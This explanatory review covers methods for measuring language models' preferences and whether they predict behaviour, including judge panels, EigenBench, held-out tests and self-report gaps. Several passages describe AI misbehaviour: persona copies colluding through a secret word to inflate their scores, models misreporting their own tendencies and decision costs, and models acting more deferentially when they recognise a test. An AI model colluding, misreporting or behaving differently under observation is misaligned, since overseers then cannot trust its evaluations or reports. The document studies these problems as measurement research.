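In a study of preferences, the same idea applies to single responses. If $q$ is how strongly a response expresses deference, a strict judge with $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1.5$ will label a response with $q = 1$ as deferential half the time, while a lenient judge with the same $a$ but $b = 1$ will do so 92% of the time. Several judges need to score the same responses, because if the strict judge scores only one AI model and the lenient judge only another, the researcher cannot separate the judges' biases from the models' preferences.

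Even then, $q_i$ contains any bias that all the judges share. If every judge favours long answers, length becomes part of the "shared preference". Ba and colleagues call it "correlation collapse" when a panel looks confident because its members make the same mistake. On their five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

Ba and colleagues use the fitted model to flag risky verdicts without knowing the right answers. Their risk score averaged an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler measure. When they compared only verdicts with the same pattern of votes, so that agreement among the judges could not help, the score still averaged 0.693. In one case, all the judges chose A although people preferred B, and the score flagged the verdict because it was highly sensitive to changed conditions. The score is useful, but an AUROC of about 0.7 leaves many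 shared errors undetected. To measure a shared bias, researchers need information from outside the panel, such as human labels for a sample of the responses.

Adding judges can also lead to double counting. Suppose the deference expressed in one response has a loading of 0.6 on the underlying trait. Even a perfect judge could not reduce the standard deviation of the trait estimate below $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.80$. But if ten imperfect judges score that response and the researcher treats their labels as independent measures of the trait, each with a loading of 0.5, the calculated standard deviation is 0.48, which is too low. Extra judges can make the score for that response more precise, but reducing the standard deviation below 0.80 requires more responses from the AI model.

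### Estimating models and judges together in EigenBench

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, treat the same language models as both subjects and judges. They collect the data in four steps:

1. Two language models respond to the same prompt, such as a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit.
2. A third model, the judge, receives a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for a value such as kindness, and comments on each response separately.
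3. The judge decides which response better meets each criterion, or declares a tie. It doesn't know which models wrote the responses, and those models didn't know the criteria.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. If its choice flips, both results count as ties.

Each model $j$ has a disposition $v_j$, a list of numbers that describes its responses. Each judge $i$ has a lens $u_i$, which describes how much weight it gives to each of those numbers, and a tie propensity $\tau_i$. The probabilities are

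$$P_i(j \succ k) = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_j}}{Z}, \qquad P_i(\text{tie}) = \frac{\tau_i\, e^{u_i \cdot (v_j + v_k)/2}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of the three possible results add up to 1. Suppose model A has the disposition (1, 0) and model B has (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0.2) and a tie propensity of 1 prefers A 47% of the time and B 21% of the time, and declares a tie in the remaining 32%. A judge with the lens (0.2, 1) has the opposite preference. Both could be applying the same constitution, but they interpret it differently.

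The data determine how far apart two models are in a judge's view, $u_i \cdot (v_j - v_k)$, but not the individual numbers in these vectors. For example, doubling the first number in every disposition and halving it in every lens changes no prediction. Chang and colleagues plot the lenses of Claude 3.5 Haiku playing 20 historical figures and describe an axis from secular to sacred, with Richard Feynman near one end and Pope Francis near the other. The order is suggestive, but the distances on such a plot depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

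To get a single score for each model, Chang and colleagues weight the judges by their own scores, so models that others consider kind have more influence on the kindness scores. They acknowledge that this may not suit every trait, since a plainspoken model isn't necessarily a good judge of plainspokenness. The weighting can also reward collusion. When they instructed several copies of a persona to use a secret word and favour responses containing it, the copies' scores rose quickly as they added more of them.

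Two tests support the method. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to hard science questions without seeing the answer key, and their combined scores ranked the models much as the key did (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.77). Seven people also judged the kindness of eight models' responses. Chang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.3130 between a person's scores and a language model's, and 0.3133 between people's scores. But the second average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so the language models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Some of the distance between people is probably noise, because each person judged only about 50 scenarios.

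Other results are less favourable to a single scale. In a larger run with 37 models, predictions of unseen comparisons kept improving until the dispositions and lenses had about 30 dimensions, so kindness, as these judges apply it, is far from one-dimensional. The scores also agree poorly with self-ratings. Grok 4 gave itself the maximum 7 for kindness but its score ranked sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and ranked third. Across the eight models, the published scores and self-ratings correlate at about 0.39 for kindness, −0.35 for conservatism and 0.08 for deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. Eight models are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but these results give little support for treating the scores and self-ratings as measures of the same trait.

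The likelihood also counts some evidence more than once. The judge gives its verdicts on all eight kindness criteria in a single output, but the fit treats them as eight independent results. A judge that prefers one response for its warmth will probably favour it on most criteria. Counting flipped choices as ties also makes a judge with a strong position bias seem to find many responses equally good. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first response regardless of its content in 24% of pairs, even with the separate comments. Adding a position term to the formula, as Wang and colleagues did for choices between tasks, would separate position bias from indifference.

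### What researchers have fitted together so far

None of these studies fits an AI model's own choices, ratings and behaviour in one likelihood. Okada and colleagues come closest with questionnaires, since the same personas both gave ratings and chose between pairs. But they estimated each persona's traits separately for the two formats and included no behavioural tasks. They could join the formats by using one set of trait levels per persona in both formulas and adding a method factor for the wish to impress.

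Chang and colleagues estimate dispositions and judges together, and in one analysis they fit human and AI judges in the same model. But they fit only comparisons of free text, not the self-ratings. Ba and colleagues model the judges but not the preferences of the AI models that wrote the answers.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with preference data without using a latent trait. It weights each benchmark question so that the weighted scores rank language models in the order users would prefer. These are simulated user preferences between models, not preferences the models hold. On one measure of helpfulness, the weighted scores correctly ordered 77.8% of pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, compared with 54.2% for unweighted scores. None of these models were used to set the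 weights. A researcher could use the same approach to find which choices and ratings predict a particular behaviour, such as asking before deleting files. They would not have to decide what the instruments have in common, but the weights would apply only to that behaviour.

Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results, unless they could pick the most useful models in advance. A joint latent-trait model also needs a large pool. With 40 independent AI models, the correlation of 0.18 between ratings and the file task would have a standard error of about 0.15. The formula for the forced-choice loading divides by that correlation, so an error that large could move the squared loading from 0.64 to 0.35, or to an impossible value above 1. With 400 models, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the squared loading would typically fall between 0.5 and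 0.9. Few researchers can run agent tasks on 400 models, especially unrelated ones, so it is more practical to raise the loading of the behavioural measure by giving each model more tasks of different kinds.

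## Testing the estimate on new behaviour

A fitted preference should predict responses that the researcher did not use to fit it. A correct prediction is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what the researcher held out.

### What to hold out

Suppose an AI model has no ordering of outcomes. In each pair it has an arbitrary favourite, unrelated to its favourites in other pairs, and it chooses that favourite 90% of the time. A researcher asks about each pair ten times, hides two of the answers at random and predicts them from the other eight. She will be right about 90% of the time by repeating the majority answer. If she hides all ten answers to a pair, her accuracy falls to 50%, because the answers to other pairs are unrelated.

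| Held out | What a correct prediction shows | Accuracy for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | The AI model repeats its answers | 90% |
| Whole pairs | Answers to different pairs fit one ordering | 50% |
| Whole items (every pair containing an outcome) | Some feature of the outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, explains the ordering | 50% |
| Whole instruments | The preference also appears in another format | 50% |
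| Whole models | The pattern extends to AI models outside the pool | 50% |

The 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o comes from held-out pairs, so it is evidence of an ordering only within one format.

Information can also leak between the data used for fitting and the data held out for testing. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a study of models' choices in economic games, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) held out all repeats and rounds of a scenario together. They also tested on whole held-out instruments, which may repeat questions from the instruments used for fitting. They therefore ran a second version of this test that removed choices from the fitting instruments if their payoffs matched those of a choice in the held-out one.

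Predictions for new AI models need a baseline as well. If 95% of models prefer saving more lives, a researcher can predict that preference in a new model with 95% accuracy without measuring anything about it. An estimate for an individual model is useful only if it predicts more accurately than the average across models does.

### Whether favoured outcomes motivate better work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested its 28 sets of utilities on a very different kind of behaviour. Every set had passed an 85% accuracy check on held-out pairs. Some of the rankings would be alarming if they guided behaviour. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

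The experiment then had three steps:

1. Take one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third, within the same subject area.
2. Give the model the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. The prompts differ only in which outcome a sponsor will fund if the entry wins.
3. Have three language-model judges compare the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and take the majority verdict.

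The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Seven models, four tasks, four subject areas and 75 comparisons for each combination gave 8,400 pairs of texts. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect better work. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
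|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome | Disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |
| Favoured outcome | The prompt without urging from the second row | 48.6% |

The 95% interval for the 51.2% figure is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one. No combination of model and task showed a clear improvement, and results were no better when utility gaps were wider.

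In the table, texts written for favoured outcomes were no better than those from the plain prompt. The models still had room to improve, since urging them produced better texts than the plain prompt in about three-quarters of comparisons.

Another possible explanation is that the models did not believe the stakes were real. Their response to the harmful outcomes shows that they didn't ignore the text about consequences, but training against helping harmful causes could produce that response even if the models didn't believe the sponsor existed. The experiment did not test belief directly. A model might also think that extra effort would hardly change its chance of winning, because it knows nothing about the other entries. A better test would use consequences that the model can observe, such as which letters it gets to read next in an environment like Tagliabue and Dung's.

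The researchers favour a third explanation, that the utilities don't motivate the models. This is plausible for effort on writing tasks, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result. But a preference in the "as if" sense can explain which options a model chooses without making the model try harder. So the result is stronger evidence against human-like desires than against preferences.

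### Where preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found preferences that carried over to some behaviours and not to others. At the UK AI Security Institute, they measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities and then observed the models in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
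|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice about an entity | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when this earns the entity a donation | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in a third, no clear relationship in two |
| Completing complex agent tasks | No effect found |

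The link weakens as the behaviour becomes less like the original question. "Which should I donate to?" is close to "Which do you prefer?", and describing the decision as subjective in the prompt may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative because nobody asked for them, but controversy could also explain them, since models may both rank controversial entities low and avoid discussing them. The effects on reading accuracy were small even in the two models that favoured preferred entities.

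### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Questionnaires written for people may fail to predict a language model's behaviour because they ask about human traits. To rule out this explanation, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and factor analysis of the answers gave five traits.

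Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of three language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows correlations across models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges | Human ratings and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
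| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' own descriptions did not match. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. After correcting for it, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings is still between −0.18 and 0.26 for every trait except verbosity. The correlation for verbosity rises to 0.71, although self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

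With only 25 models, the figure for any single trait is uncertain. The interval for responsiveness, for example, runs from −0.21 to 0.46. The mean across traits, 0.09, is more certain, with an upper limit of 0.18. The test also used only four prompts per trait, so a model's self-reported caution might match its behaviour better in other situations.

In the responsiveness row, self-reports agreed much more with language-model judges than with people (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests). Validating the questionnaire only against language-model judges could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that it measured responsiveness fairly well.

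### Whether models can name what drives their choices

A model that describes its general habits badly might still correctly explain a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* with choices between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

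Freedman and Toni fitted a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute to the choices in 400 problems. If $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A is better than B on attribute $f$, then

$$P(A) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f\Big)$$

They treated the attribute with the largest contribution $\beta_f d_f$ towards the predicted choice as the driver of that choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and 2, so safety is the driver.

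On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. The attribute the models named matched the one that drove the choice in 61.0% of cases. They almost never named an attribute that was irrelevant by design, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

The models explain themselves better than the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% suggests. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favours that option, so a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice will not match the driver. If models always name such an attribute, they can match the driver in only 80.4% of cases, and they do so in about 76% of those. The question is also ambiguous. In the example, a model that answers "efficacy" has correctly named the attribute with the larger weight, even though that attribute is not the driver.

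Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked for something harder. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, had four models diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three actions are

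$$\text{ill: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{healthy: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and asked the model what costs it would use.

Suppose a model's decisions imply costs of 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferring. For a patient with a 15% chance of illness, the expected costs are 0.85 for "ill", 0.45 for "healthy" and 0.60 for deferring, so it should answer "healthy". If the model claims that a missed illness costs 10, the cost of "healthy" rises to 1.5, and its stated objective tells it to defer. Real models exaggerated the cost of missed illness in this direction, and their stated costs matched their decisions poorly:

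| AI model | Decisions matching stated costs | Decisions matching fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison gives the fitted costs an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues don't report scoring them on decisions left out of the fitting. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a very low cost of deferring reproduces those choices but shows little about how the model weighs errors. For Llama, the fitted costs were only slightly better than the stated ones.

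A stricter test used the fitted costs to predict how a new prompt would change the results. The predicted and actual reductions in losses correlated at 0.56 when the prompt told models which costs to use, and at −0.26 when it gave them the correct probability of illness. Adding a probability also changed the costs that the decisions implied. Refitting the costs after the new prompts raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but by then the researchers had already seen the decisions.

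### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* compares models' answers to 23 general questions, each worded in about ten ways, with their choices in specific scenarios. The deviation is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle in its general answers and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. For example, rates of 90% and 55% give a deviation of 0.35. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.62) and least on fairness (0.20).

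Some of this is sampling noise. With ten answers in each format, a model that picked principles at random would show an average deviation of about 0.18. Some of the general questions also don't ask about the model's own preference. One asks whether people put looks above money when choosing partners, while its scenarios have the model choose a partner as Peter or Kate. A model can correctly describe what most people do and still choose differently in those scenarios.

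In other cases the scenario changes the stakes. The general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one scenario the car would hit two people. A model can accept the first trade and reject the second without contradicting itself. The study shows that models' general answers predict their particular choices poorly, but not that the models lack principles.

Abels and colleagues provide better evidence because they describe choices in different settings by how much weight the model puts on the same four things: its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Three open-weight models made one-off choices in 15 instruments and also played three games, which involved contributing to a common good, preventing a shared loss and using a limited resource. All three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the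 one-off choices, but almost none in any of the games.

To test whether this mattered, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the one-off choices to predict the models' choices in the last round of each game, where planning ahead plays no part. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. By contrast, weights and decision habits fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others.

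The games differ from the one-off choices in ways that could explain this without any change in preferences. The prompt included the fixed rule the partner followed, so a model may have treated the partner as a program whose earnings benefit nobody. The environmental outcomes in the games were also abstract units, whereas some one-off tasks involved real emission permits.

### Three explanations of the gap

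The model may never have had the preference. The strongest evidence for this is the writing experiment, where highly consistent choices had no detectable effect on effort. A model can rank 1,000 saved lives above ten because it knows which outcome people consider better, just as it can rank cities by population. If so, the utilities measure the model's knowledge about values, and researchers should expect them to predict only answers to similar questions.

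**Self-report is a poor measure.** The best evidence is that, in diagnoses and product choices, a model's past decisions predicted its behaviour better than its own account did. Contreras also found almost no correlation (−0.07 on average) between how two kinds of self-report, rating items and multiple-choice scenarios, ranked models on the same tendency. But poor self-report can't explain the game results, because Abels and colleagues compared choices with other choices.

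**Preferences depend on context.** *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) supports this by testing a prediction from research on human shoppers. Every model chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as buying a special treat, than when it suggested an ordinary purchase. On average, pleasure cues more than doubled the rate. Without a prediction made in advance, a researcher could attribute any mismatch to some difference in context.

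Hung's finding that most differences between models' profiles change with the instrument is compatible with all three explanations. To separate them, researchers could give many models two behavioural tasks on the same subject, each in two contexts. For deference to oversight, the tasks might be deleting files and publishing code, with a supervisor either online or away. The models would also say what they would do in each context. After correction for noise, the explanations predict different correlations across models:

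| Explanation | Two tasks, same context | Two tasks, different contexts | Task and self-report, same context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Low | Low | Low |
| Poor self-report | High | High | Low |
| Dependence on context | High | Low | High |

Real results may well be high, low and low, which would mean that preferences depend on context and that models report them inaccurately. That would fit the medical study, where models misstated their costs and a new prompt changed the costs their decisions implied.

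### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose an agent asks before deleting files in 60% of ordinary runs but always asks when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test runs, it will ask in $0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 80\%$ of them. Held-out tests won't reveal this overestimate if the agent recognises them equally often, because it will ask in 80% of those too.

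Recognising tests can also distort comparisons. If only some models recognise tests, differences in recognition will look like differences in deference. If models recognise artificial-looking items as tests more often, those items will seem easier than realistic ones, and the fitted difficulties will partly measure how obvious each test is.

An improbable response pattern can sometimes be a sign that a model has recognised some items as tests. For example, suppose a model with a trait level of 0 responds to four equally discriminating items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The probability that it passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones is about 0.41, while the probability of the reverse pattern is about 0.001. Both patterns contain two passes and give the same trait estimate, but a model with the reverse pattern may have recognised the two hard items as tests.

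But the AI model may also have misread the easy items, or a second trait or a scoring error may have affected the results. The pattern shows that the statistical model fits these responses badly, but not why. Chance also produces some improbable patterns. With a 1% cutoff and 200 AI models, a researcher should expect about two false alarms.

A normal response pattern doesn't rule out that the model recognised the test. A model that recognises every item as a test may act throughout as though its trait level were two units higher, and its responses would then look exactly like those of a model that really is more deferential. To detect this, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's ordinary work. They can also compare matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests. If the model is less likely to ask before deleting in the realistic versions,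 the original score was probably too high. If it asks equally often in both versions, it may still have recognised both as tests.
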